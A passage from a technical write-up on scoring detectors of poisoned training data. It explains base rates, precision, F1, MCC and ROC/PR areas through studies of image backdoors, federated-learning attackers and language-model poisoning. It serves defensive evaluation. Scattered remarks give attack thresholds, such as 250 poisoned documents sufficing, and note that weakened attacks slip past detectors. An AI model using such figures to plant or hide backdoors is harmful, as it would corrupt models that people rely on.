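In a dataset of 400 million images with 40,000 poisoned, the detector would raise 39,600 correct flags and about four million false ones.

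The figures for language models are more extreme. Suppose clean documents average about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), the same as the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study. The smallest model's training text would then contain about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. With 250 poisoned documents in each, one flag in 290 would be correct in the smaller dataset and one in about 6,250 in the larger. A smaller share of the same detector's flags is correct in the larger dataset because false flags increase with its size while the number of poisoned documents stays fixed. A filter might do better against random text, because such text is unusual, but an attacker could choose poison that reads normally.

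A detector's false positive rate is the chance that it flags a clean item. Concluding from a 1% false positive rate that a flagged item is 99% likely to be poisoned is the base rate fallacy. It confuses the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged item is clean, which also depends on how many of the items are clean. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits the performance of systems that watch computers for break-ins, because intrusions are rare compared with normal activity. His "Bayesian detection rate", the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, corresponds to precision here.

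Rewriting the formula as odds makes it clear why false alarms matter so much:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

If a detector already catches half of the poison, raising its TPR can at most double the odds that a flag is correct, while lowering its FPR from 1% to 0.01% multiplies those odds by 100. At a base rate of 0.01%, even a detector that catches all the poison needs an FPR of about 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct.

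### How often security papers neglect the base rate

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. In more than half of the papers, they found at least some use of inappropriate performance measures, such as measures that hide the effect of unequal class sizes. They marked the base rate fallacy as present in 10% of the papers, but they counted papers with a partial problem separately. With those included, each of the ten mistakes affected at least 17% of the papers.

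Arp and colleagues distinguish between the two mistakes. A paper that reports only accuracy uses an inappropriate measure. A paper commits the base rate fallacy if it reports the TPR and FPR correctly but presents a 1% FPR as negligible even though attacks are rare.

They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of the 135 contacted replied. Of those, 77% agreed that the base rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, far more than one might expect from the 10%. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, which would lower their count, and the survey asked about the field in general. The respondents had worked on only 13 of the 30 papers, so neither figure is a precise estimate for security research as a whole.

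The 30 papers cover topics such as malware, network intrusions and software vulnerabilities, but not the detection of poisoned training data. The figures therefore show that the mistake is common in related work, but it could be more or less common in papers on poisoning detectors. A later review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), shares three authors with the first. It covers 72 papers and nine mistakes that language models have introduced or made more relevant, so its counts don't update the 10%.

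### Recomputing a score for another base rate

An evaluator can measure the TPR and FPR on a test set with plenty of poisoned samples. Nobody knows the true base rate π, so the evaluator should then put these rates into the formulas for accuracy and precision with several plausible values of π. The result for the laboratory's own base rate should match the published score, which checks the arithmetic.

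SAGE, Han and colleagues' detector, had a TPR of 96.1% and an FPR of 0.84% against medium-strength gradient matching. The table applies these rates to several base rates, but only the 1% row describes the experiment.

| Base rate | Share of all items flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 92.7% | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 99.1% | 99% |
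| 0.1% | 0.9% | 10.3% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 99.99% |

Accuracy rises slightly from the top row to the bottom, while precision falls from 93% to 1%. SAGE beats the flag-nothing baseline only in the first two rows. A paper that tested the same detector on a test set with 10% poison could report high accuracy and high precision, and both figures would be correct for that set.

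The FPR needs to be measured much more finely than the TPR. At a base rate of 0.01%, lowering the TPR from 96% to 95% barely changes precision, but lowering the FPR from 0.8% to 0.1% makes precision about seven times as high. The test set therefore needs a large number of clean items. If a detector flags none of n independent clean items, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% confidence limit for its FPR at about 3/n. To support a claim of at least 50% precision at a base rate of 0.01%, a detector that catches all the poison would have to flag none of about 30,000 clean items.

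Tests with a hundred clients fall far short of this. Jia and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, and FLForensics flagged none of the 300 honest clients across the four tests. Even if these clients were independent, the true FPR could be as high as about 1%, and at a base rate of 0.1% precision could then be as low as 9%. The clients are not independent, because FLForensics can flag a whole cluster at once.

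The clean and poisoned test items also need to resemble those the detector will be used on. Arp and colleagues showed this with a detector of malicious Android apps. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and the detector had a recall of 96.4%. When they took the malicious apps from Google's store as well, recall fell to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the first test, the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. An evaluator who adds poisoned items from another source to a test set could create the same shortcut, and adjusting for the base rate would not correct it.

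### When the error rates change with the base rate

The recalculation assumes that the TPR and FPR stay the same when the share of poison changes. This is most plausible for a detector that classifies each item separately against a fixed standard. SAGE nearly does this, since it compares each image with the same small set of verified examples, using a network trained on other data. Adding clean images to the dataset therefore does not change how it classifies the existing ones.

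But SAGE needs some confirmed poisons to start with, and in the test above it had two. To find two by random inspection, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would have to check about 200 images on average at a base rate of 1%, and about 20,000 at 0.01%. Han and colleagues suggest that investigations of earlier incidents could supply confirmed poisons. Without such a source, SAGE may not be usable at the lower base rate, however good its TPR and FPR are.

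For detectors that compare items with one another, the assumption can fail badly. One version of the detector that Dou and colleagues propose calculates how well each client's model performs on artificial data. As their introduction describes it, the server treats a client as honest if its loss, a measure of error, is below the median and flags the rest. Taken literally, this rule flags about half of the clients however many are malicious. If all the malicious clients are in the flagged half, then

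FPR = (0.5 − π) / (1 − π).

The rule flags 29% of honest clients when 30% of clients are malicious and almost 50% when 0.1% are. An evaluator who measured 29% in the laboratory and assumed it would hold elsewhere would greatly underestimate false alarms. In the many rounds with no malicious clients, the rule would flag half of the honest ones.

Clustering can fail even more abruptly. Adjusting the activation clustering results of Schulth and colleagues from 33% poison to 2% gives a predicted accuracy of 99.9%, but the measured accuracy was 56.3%.

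The results for FLForensics are much closer to the assumption.

| Malicious clients | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 96.7% | 0% | 99% |
| 40% | 95% | 0% | 98% |

If Jia and colleagues had tested only the 10% case, the recalculation would have predicted 100% accuracy at a base rate of 40%, two percentage points too high. The difference comes from two missed clients, so it could be chance. The test also covers only a fourfold range of base rates, whereas going from 10% to 0.1% would be a hundredfold change.

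Both of FLForensics's error rates could get worse as the base rate falls if fewer malicious clients also mean a weaker attack, because a weak attack leaves it little to find. When Jia and colleagues shrank the trigger to two by two pixels, the attack almost never succeeded, and FLForensics missed every malicious client and flagged 12.5% of the honest ones. They regard this as a dilemma for the attacker, who can avoid detection only by making the attack ineffective. That is reasonable for the missed clients, but FLForensics still flags honest ones.

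An evaluator can test the assumption that the TPR and FPR stay the same as the base rate falls by keeping the number of poisoned items constant and adding clean ones in steps. Results from Souly and colleagues suggest that removing poisoned items instead would change the attack's strength as well as the base rate. If the TPR and FPR stay steady over several steps, the evaluator has some basis for extrapolating them to a slightly lower base rate. If they don't, the detector needs to be tested at the base rate where it will be used.

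### When low precision is acceptable

The effect of a 1% precision depends on what happens to the flagged items. If a developer deletes everything that the 99% TPR, 1% FPR detector flags in a dataset of 400 million images, this removes all but 400 of the 40,000 poisoned images, along with about four million clean ones. Losing that 1% of the data may hardly affect the trained model, but it matters more if the false flags are concentrated in a rare class, because four million images could be most of that class.

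When flagged images are deleted, the FPR is a better guide than precision to how much clean data is lost. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking each downloaded image against a digital fingerprint taken when the dataset was assembled. This would catch images that an attacker swaps after buying a domain, but it also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. They found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45% of the dataset, had changed noticeably by August 2022. The check's precision would be a fraction of a percent, close to the 1% in the previous example, but the developer would lose almost half of the data instead of a hundredth.

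False flags do more harm when a federated network removes the flagged clients, because each one excludes an honest participant. In one test on tweets, FLForensics caught all 20 malicious clients and flagged two of the 80 honest ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 91%. At the same error rates, in a network of one million clients with 0.1% malicious, it would remove all 1,000 malicious clients and about 25,000 honest ones. Precision would fall to about 4%, but accuracy would fall only from 98% to 97.5%.

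In one of their tests, Jia and colleagues found that the honest clients wrongly flagged were ones with many examples of the attacker's chosen class. Expelling them would remove some of the best data for that class.

An operator can wait before acting on a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for systems in which hackers are rare, since acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. A simple way to wait is to require two flags from separate rounds. With a TPR of 99%, an FPR of 1% and 0.1% of clients malicious, this would raise precision from 9% to 91% if the two flags were independent. But an honest client with unusual data is likely to be flagged for the same reason each time, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

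Human reviewers have to check every flag, correct or not, and at ten seconds per image, the four million flags in the large dataset would take more than 11,000 hours. Ten seconds is optimistic, since Han and colleagues argue that reliable checking of clean-label poison needs careful study of each image. If the reviewers missed 86% of the poison, as professional annotators did in the study mentioned earlier, they would confirm only about 5,500 of the 39,600 correctly flagged images and return the rest to the training data.

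## Choosing a score for a detector with a fixed threshold

Many detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag the items that score above a threshold. With the threshold fixed, a detector has one TPR and one FPR. A detector that catches more poison than another and raises fewer false alarms is better at every base rate. If it catches more poison but raises more false alarms, the evaluator has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each extra poisoned item caught. Every single-number score has such a ratio built in, though few papers state it.

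### Expected cost

The most direct score uses an exchange rate that the evaluator chooses. Its formula charges one cost for each poisoned item the detector misses and another for each clean item it flags:

expected cost per item = π · FNR · (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) · FPR · (cost of a false positive).

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues for this score over more popular ones. It appears in statistics textbooks, and speaker recognition researchers use it routinely when testing systems, but Ferrer finds that it is rare elsewhere in machine learning. As with precision, the evaluator can calculate it with the base rate expected when the detector is in use.

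Ranking detectors requires only the ratio of the harm done by a miss to the harm done by a false positive. Call this ratio r. If r is 1, the expected harm is proportional to the share of examples the detector misclassifies, which is one minus its accuracy. Accuracy is therefore the right score when the two errors do equal harm and the test set has the same share of poisoned examples as the data the detector will examine. Someone removing randomly flipped labels from a small medical dataset might be in this position, since keeping one wrong label could do about as much harm as losing one good record. Low accuracy would then be a fair score for a sensitive detector that raises many false alarms.

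Accuracy can also rank detectors correctly when the costs differ, if the test set contains more poison than the real data. The extra poison gives misses more weight, just as a higher cost would. The ranking is right for

r = [test π / (1 − test π)] / [real π / (1 − real π)].

For example, accuracy measured with 30% malicious clients ranks detectors correctly for a network with 1% malicious clients if missing one malicious client is as bad as expelling 42 honest ones. This assumes that each detector's error rates are the same in both settings. Few evaluators have probably considered how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm when choosing their test set.

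The ratio matters a great deal when poison is rare. Detector A, with the higher TPR and the higher FPR, has a lower expected cost than detector B when

r > (1 − π)/π × (extra FPR of A) / (gain in TPR of A).

On the imbalanced photographs described earlier, RPP had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 9.2%, while ABL had a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 0.2%. At a base rate of 1%, RPP is better than ABL if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false positive (99 × 0.09 = 8.9). At a base rate of 0.3%, a miss has to be about 30 times as bad.

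To make the costs easier to read, Ferrer divides them by the cost of a trivial detector that flags either nothing or everything, whichever cost is lower. A result below 1 means the detector is worth using, and a result above 1 means the defender would be better off with the trivial one. The next table shows the results for three of the detectors at a base rate of 1%.

| Detector | r = 1 | r = 5 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
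|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| RPP | 9.11 | 1.82 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| ABL | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

If a miss is as bad as a false positive, none of the three detectors improves on flagging nothing. Activation clustering is the best choice when r is between about 1 and 14, and RPP is the best above that. ABL is never worth using, although its accuracy at this base rate is 98.8%.

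Ferrer recommends setting the costs with experts in the application. For poisoning, these experts will often disagree, so it makes sense to calculate the expected cost for several values of r and find where the ranking changes. A defender who is sure that a missed backdoor image is worse than 14 lost photographs doesn't need a more exact figure to choose RPP.

The formula also assumes that every missed document does the same harm, which is only roughly true of poisoning. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack but 100 were not. Missing a few documents might therefore do no harm, while missing a few more might let the attack succeed.

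### How F1, balanced accuracy, J and MCC change with the base rate

The formulas for the usual alternatives to accuracy use the four counts in the confusion matrix. TP is the number of poisoned items flagged, FN the number of poisoned items missed, FP the number of clean items flagged, and TN the number of clean items passed.

F1 = 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

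Youden's J = TPR − FPR

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is close to the smaller of the two when they differ a lot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on poisoned items and on clean ones. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so it is the same measure on another scale. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels, with both coded as 0 or 1. F1 and balanced accuracy range from 0 to 1, and J and MCC range from −1 to 1.

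The table shows all of them for one detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 31.3% | 0.46 | 0.52 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 4.3% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 94% | 0.88 |

The detector distinguishes poisoned items from clean ones equally well in every row. As poison becomes rarer, accuracy rises, F1 and MCC fall, and balanced accuracy and J stay the same.

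The scores differ because they put different prices on a miss. The price can be calculated by asking how many extra false positives would cancel the gain from catching one more poisoned item. For the same detector, the results are:

| Base rate | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 99 |
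| 0.1% | 1 | 23 | 45 | 999 |

When half the items are poisoned, the number of false positives that offsets one more detected poisoned item is close to 1 under every score, so the choice of score makes little difference. When 0.1% are poisoned, that number ranges from one to almost a thousand, depending on the score.

F1 weights a miss (2 − F1)/F1 times as heavily as a false positive, so the weight depends on how well the detector is already doing. With an F1 of 0.08, one extra caught item is worth 23 false positives, but with an F1 of 0.94 it is worth about one. There is no reason to expect a defender's actual losses to follow this pattern. The more general F-beta score lets the evaluator choose how much weight to give recall. Ferrer shows that one minus F-beta equals the expected cost with r = β², divided by a quantity that grows with the number of flagged items. If two detectors have the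 same expected cost, F-beta therefore favours the one that flags more. Ferrer sees no reason to reward flagging more items, and recommends assigning a higher cost to misses instead.

### Reading a published F1

F1 leaves out the clean items that the detector correctly passes, so it depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. At a base rate of 1%, the detector in the tables has an F1 of 0.46 when "poisoned" is the positive class and 0.99 when "clean" is.

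F1 also has no fixed value for a useless detector. A detector that flags nothing scores zero, while one that flags everything scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate. That is 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.02 at 1%. A published F1 should at least be higher than the score from flagging everything at the same base rate.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* and reported both accuracy and F1. They added a small pattern to the corner of images of handwritten digits and relabelled each one as the next digit, so that 10% of the images in each class were poisoned. To decide whether one of the two clusters in a class was poisoned, they trained a new network without that cluster and checked whether it assigned the removed images to their labelled class or to another.

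As a comparison, clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 of 15.8%. The accuracy is slightly better than a coin toss but far below the 90% that a detector would score by flagging nothing. The F1 is also below the 18.2% for flagging everything. These two scores and the base rate imply that the TPR and FPR were both about 39%, so over all ten classes, the raw clustering did no better than flagging 39% of the images at random.

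The results varied widely by class. By the same calculation, the raw clustering caught about 98% of the poison among images labelled 0 but almost none among those labelled 1. This difference is much clearer in the F1 scores (48.6% and 0.07%) than in the accuracies (79.2% and 58.9%). With 33% poison, the raw clustering improved to an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 of 86.4%, which corresponds to a TPR of about 88% and an FPR of about 8%.

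Chen and colleagues report that activation clustering had an accuracy of 99.97% and an F1 of 99.96% over all classes. These figures cannot both come from data with 10% poison, because an accuracy of 99.97% would then limit F1 to about 99.9%. The discrepancy is clearer for images labelled 0, where the reported accuracy of 99.89% would limit F1 to about 99.5%, but the reported F1 is 99.83%. The figures for that class would fit a poison share of about a third, so they may come from the 33% test, for which Chen and colleagues say the results were nearly identical. The method clearly worked well on these digits, but the table is weak evidence of how well it worked at 10%.

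Readers cannot recover a detector's two error rates from F1 alone. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of two image datasets and compared four detectors only by F1. When they poisoned every class of the Tiny ImageNet dataset with a simple patch, AGPD, an existing detector, averaged an F1 of 33.9%. A detector with this F1 could catch all the poison but flag 43% of the clean images, or it could flag no clean images but miss 80% of the poison. A defender might accept the first detector but would have little use for the second.

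Readers also can't adjust the score to another base rate without the error rates. If a detector's F1 is 0.99 at 10% poison, then at a base rate of 0.1% it would stay at 0.99 if all the errors were misses, but fall to 0.47 if they were all false alarms. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) recommends recalculating precision for the real base rate and then F1 from the result, which requires precision and recall separately.

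*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) reports precision and recall separately. Its detector, FLANDERS, looks for malicious clients in federated learning. It uses the models from earlier rounds to forecast the model each client will send, then flags the clients whose models are furthest from the forecast. Gabrielli and colleagues simulated 100 clients and chose new malicious ones in every round, so an honest client could become malicious later.

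With 20% of clients malicious, FLANDERS had a precision and recall of 1.0 in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The other three all involved an attack that searches for the most damaging model update, and both figures fell to 0.13 on two datasets and 0.58 on a third. FLDetector, the existing method used for comparison, had a precision and recall between 0.18 and 0.22 in all 16 combinations. With 80% of clients malicious, both figures were 1.0 for FLANDERS in every combination and about 0.80 for FLDetector.

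FLDetector's precision rises from 0.20 to 0.80 only because the share of malicious clients rises from 20% to 80%. Flagging clients at random would give the same precision. FLDetector's J is about zero in both tests. Its accuracy is about 68% in both, while the better trivial detector gets 80% by flagging nothing in the first test and everything in the second. FLANDERS's precision of 0.13 is below the 0.20 expected by chance.

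In all of these results, precision equals recall. That happens when a detector flags exactly as many clients as are malicious, because each missed malicious client is then matched by one false alarm. Gabrielli and colleagues present FLANDERS as working without knowledge of the number of malicious clients, but they appear to have set both methods to flag the true number. In a real network the operator would have to guess that number, and a wrong guess would lower precision or recall.

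### Balanced accuracy and J when poison is rare

Balanced accuracy and J avoid the problem with random guessing, since a random detector always has a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of zero. They can also be compared across tests with different base rates, as long as the error rates don't depend on the base rate.

The drawback of rates measured within one class is that they don't measure how many flags are correct. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) notes that they give only a partial view because they don't change with the base rate. The detector in the tables keeps its balanced accuracy of 94% at a base rate of 0.1%, where fewer than one flag in 20 is correct.

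Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy is the expected cost with each error weighted by the inverse of its class's frequency. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss therefore counts 999 times as much as a false positive. The same detector has a J of 0.88, as does one with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 12%. Among 100,000 items, 100 of them poisoned, the first catches 90 poisoned items and flags about 2,000 clean ones, while the second catches all 100 but flags about 12,000 clean ones. The two are equally good only for a defender who would give up almost a thousand clean items to remove one more poisoned item.

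*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* uses J to test whether a company that trains models for customers has hidden a backdoor in one. The paper says it chose J because J works on unbalanced data and, unlike F1, counts the models correctly passed as clean. The method also sets its threshold by maximising J on models that a consumer protection authority has trained itself.

In the experiments, each pool had 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, so J moved in steps of about 0.07. Several versions of the method reached a J of 1.00 on models trained to resist small changes to their inputs. With ordinary training and the default type of network, the recommended version had a J of 0.86 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, or two wrong verdicts out of 28. On two other types of network, also with ordinary training, it reached 1.00. Accuracy in a balanced pool is (J + 1)/2, so a J of 0.86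 corresponds to 93% accuracy, and ranking detectors by J or by accuracy gives the same order.

A J of 0.86 fits whether the two wrong verdicts were false accusations or misses, but the consequences would differ. Suppose 1% of companies insert a backdoor. If both errors were false accusations, the FPR would be 14%, and only about 7% of accused companies would be guilty. If both were misses, the measured FPR would be zero, although with 14 clean models the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. An authority that wants to avoid accusing honest companies should give false positives more weight than J does. The paper notes that the authority could use another measure to set the threshold, and it plots the FPR and FNR separately.

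### The dispute over MCC

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC for all evaluations of yes-or-no classifiers, mainly because it uses all four counts in the confusion matrix and is high only when the classifier does well on both classes. The score stays the same if the positive and negative classes are swapped, and a coin toss has an expected MCC of zero. For a detector that flags nothing, the formula gives zero divided by zero, but they show that MCC approaches zero as the counts in the empty cells approach zero, and they define it as zero.

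Chicco and Jurman have since argued for MCC over other scores too. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) also compares it with J. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes it as the standard measure in place of ROC AUC, a popular score that covers all thresholds at once.

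MCC makes it easy to spot a detector that finds nothing. Thiyagarajan and Williams (2025), in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data*, compared it with accuracy on recorded network traffic. Their study is about network intrusions, not poisoning, but the attacks are similarly rare. One dataset had 36 attacks among 20,036 records. Several classifiers found none of them and had an MCC of zero, but their accuracy was still about 99.82%. Another found all 36 and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy of 99.995% and an MCC of 0.986.

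Accuracy ranked these classifiers correctly. Only a perfect classifier could be more accurate than the one whose sole error on 20,036 records was a false alarm, so Thiyagarajan and Williams are wrong to say that some weaker models were slightly more accurate. But the gap in accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points, which looks negligible. A classifier that flags nothing also scores 99.82%, so comparing the scores with that baseline would have exposed the failures without MCC.

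The main objection to MCC is that it depends on the base rate. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) describes MCC as reliable on imbalanced data, but lists this dependence as a drawback because it hinders comparisons between datasets. For a detector that flags a share q of all items, the relation to J is

MCC = J × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))].

The second factor is 1 when the detector flags as many items as are poisoned. It becomes small when false alarms greatly outnumber the poisoned items. In the earlier table, it lowers the MCC from 0.88 to 0.19 while the detector's error rates stay the same. The same detector could therefore have an MCC of 0.85 in a test with 10% poison and 0.52 in a test with 1%.

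The base rate can reverse the ranking of two detectors. At their published error rates, RPP has a higher MCC than activation clustering when 20% of the images are poisoned (0.81 against 0.57). When 1% are poisoned, activation clustering has the higher MCC (0.44 against 0.30), although it misses three fifths of the poisoned images.

Thiyagarajan and Williams have the same problem when they rank classifiers by their average MCC on three datasets, where attacks make up 0.022% to 9.8% of the data. The rarest attack has 11 examples. If a classifier catches all 11 and raises one false alarm, its MCC drops from 1 to 0.957. On the dataset with 2,180 attacks, one false alarm would lower a perfect score by about 0.0002. The average MCCs of the top two classifiers differ by 0.6 points on a scale of 100, and their scores on the rarest attack, 100 and 90.9, differ by one miss and one false alarm.

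MCC's dependence on the base rate is useful when the test set has the base rate expected in use, or when the evaluator recalculates MCC for that base rate from the TPR and FPR. Someone who has to check every flag cares that only 4% of them are correct, and J doesn't measure this. The dependence doesn't help when comparing published scores from tests with different amounts of poison.

Chicco and Jurman also claim that a high MCC, unlike a high value of any other score, guarantees that a classifier gets most of both classes right. J has this property too, since a J of 0.88 requires a TPR of at least 88% and an FPR of at most 12%. MCC is less strict than J about misses. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that catches 40% of the poison and flags nothing else has an MCC of 0.63, while one that catches all the poison and flags 2% of the clean items has an MCC of 0.57. The second detector does less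 expected harm if a miss is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false positive, which is likely for most backdoors.

Ferrer's objection is more basic. MCC, like F1, gives misses a weight that nobody chose and that changes with the base rate and the detector. Ferrer would rather have the evaluator state how bad each kind of error is. Chicco and Jurman's approach doesn't require this, which is a practical advantage because a researcher testing a general-purpose detector may not know. But MCC's built-in weight could still be far from what a particular defender would choose.

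A paper can leave the choice of score to its readers by reporting the TPR, the FPR, the base rate and the total number of items. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* notes that these four numbers are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix. Readers can then calculate any of these scores, including the expected cost with their own value of r.

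## Comparing detectors across thresholds and at low false positive rates

A detector that gives each item a suspicion score can run at many thresholds. Lowering the threshold makes it flag more items, so the TPR and the FPR both rise or stay the same. If two papers each report one threshold, their detectors may seem to differ only because the teams chose different thresholds. Researchers avoid this problem by plotting results for every threshold, reporting the area under the curve, or comparing TPRs at the same FPR.

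### What the two curves and their areas measure

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR. It starts at the lower left, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where the detector flags everything. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) at the same thresholds.

Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 items from most to least suspicious, and the two poisoned ones come 2nd and 100th. If it flags the top two items, it flags one poisoned item and one clean one, so recall and precision are both 50%. To catch the other poisoned item, it has to flag 100 items, and precision falls to 2%.

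The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. Of the 998 clean items, one outranks the first poisoned item and 98 outrank the second. The AUROC is therefore 1 − (1 + 98)/(2 × 998), or 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is usually calculated as the average of the precisions at each poisoned item. Here that is (50% + 2%)/2, or 0.26. Random scores would give roughly the base rate, 0.002. The same ranking looks mediocre by AUPRC but excellent by the area under the ROC curve.

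Arp and colleagues show a similar contrast on artificial data with one positive item for every hundred negative ones. The ROC curve looks excellent, but precision is too low for many security uses. At that ratio, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% sits near the top left corner of the ROC plot, where a perfect detector would be. Yet it flags 500 clean items for every 90 poisoned ones, so its precision is 15%. For at least half of its flags to be correct, a detector needs an FPR of 1% or less, which is the leftmost hundredth of the plot.

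AUROC gives no special weight to low false positive rates (FPRs). Brabec and Machlica estimate that a network intrusion detector is usable only at FPRs up to 0.01%, so 99.99% of the area under its curve comes from thresholds nobody would choose. They plot two ROC curves for a task with a class ratio of 1 to 1,000, and the curve with a 5% larger area is worse at the low FPRs that matter. If a paper has to report an area, they recommend calculating it only over the usable range.

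### The dispute over the precision-recall area

Because AUROC can be high even when precision is poor, many papers recommend AUPRC for rare classes. But AUPRC, like precision, depends on the base rate of the test set. Brabec and Machlica recommend the precision-recall curve when someone has to review every flag. However, researchers often keep every example of the rare class and discard many of the common one. In that case, Brabec and Machlica prefer either a ROC curve with a discussion of the real base rate or precision recalculated for that rate.

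Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, give an example from a related task, detecting harmful prompts sent to chatbots. The existing detector LlamaGuard had an AUPRC of 0.70 on the ToxicChat dataset, where 7% of the test prompts were toxic. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, where 26% were toxic, its AUPRC was 0.93. The toxic prompts in the second dataset were also easier to recognise, which explains part of the rise, but the base rate has a large effect by itself. At an FPR of 1%, LlamaGuard caught 49.7% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, which corresponds to a precision of 79%. With the same error rates, precision at the second dataset's base rate would be 94%.

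McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the usual advice is wrong even when the test set has the right base rate. They rewrite the two areas as

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all items flagged).

The averages use each poisoned item's score in turn as the threshold. AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of items flagged, so false positives count most at high thresholds, where the detector flags few items.

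In the invented ranking, moving the first poisoned item from 2nd to 1st place raises AUROC by 0.0005, as does moving the other from 100th to 99th. But the first move raises AUPRC from 0.26 to 0.51, while the second raises it by only 0.0001. McDermott and colleagues prove that moving a poisoned item above the clean item directly ahead of it always raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is higher in the ranking.

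They conclude that the choice should depend on how people will use the detector, and that a rare positive class is not in itself a reason to choose AUPRC. They recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses, and AUROC when misses do serious harm or the harm from each kind of error is unknown.

They also find that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. They simulated two groups, the first with 5% positives and the second with 1%. When they repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUPRC, the ranking improved mainly within the first group, and in one version of the simulation it got worse within the second. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both. On four real datasets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives. In poisoning detection, the groups could be websites that supply training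 images. A developer who tuned a detector by AUPRC might improve it on a heavily poisoned site and neglect the others.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. This poor sourcing doesn't by itself make the advice wrong.

Their own advice to use AUROC when misses are much worse than false positives is doubtful for very rare poison. They reason that a defender who fears misses will choose a low threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking matter less. But suppose the base rate is 0.1% and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false positive. By the expected-cost formula, running the detector is then better than flagging nothing only if its TPR is at least about ten times its FPR. The TPR can't exceed 100%, so the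 FPR has to stay below about 10%, which makes about nine tenths of the ROC plot irrelevant to this defender.

AUPRC doesn't solve this problem, because its emphasis on the top of the ranking may not match the defender's costs either. If the costs are known, it is better to compare each detector's expected cost at its best threshold. McDermott and colleagues don't object to reporting both areas, or the full curves, which let readers look at the part they need.

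### TPR at a fixed low FPR

An evaluator can also choose the highest FPR that a defender could tolerate, set each detector's threshold to give that FPR, and compare the TPRs. This doesn't require an exact weight for each type of error. Like J, these TPRs don't depend directly on the base rate.

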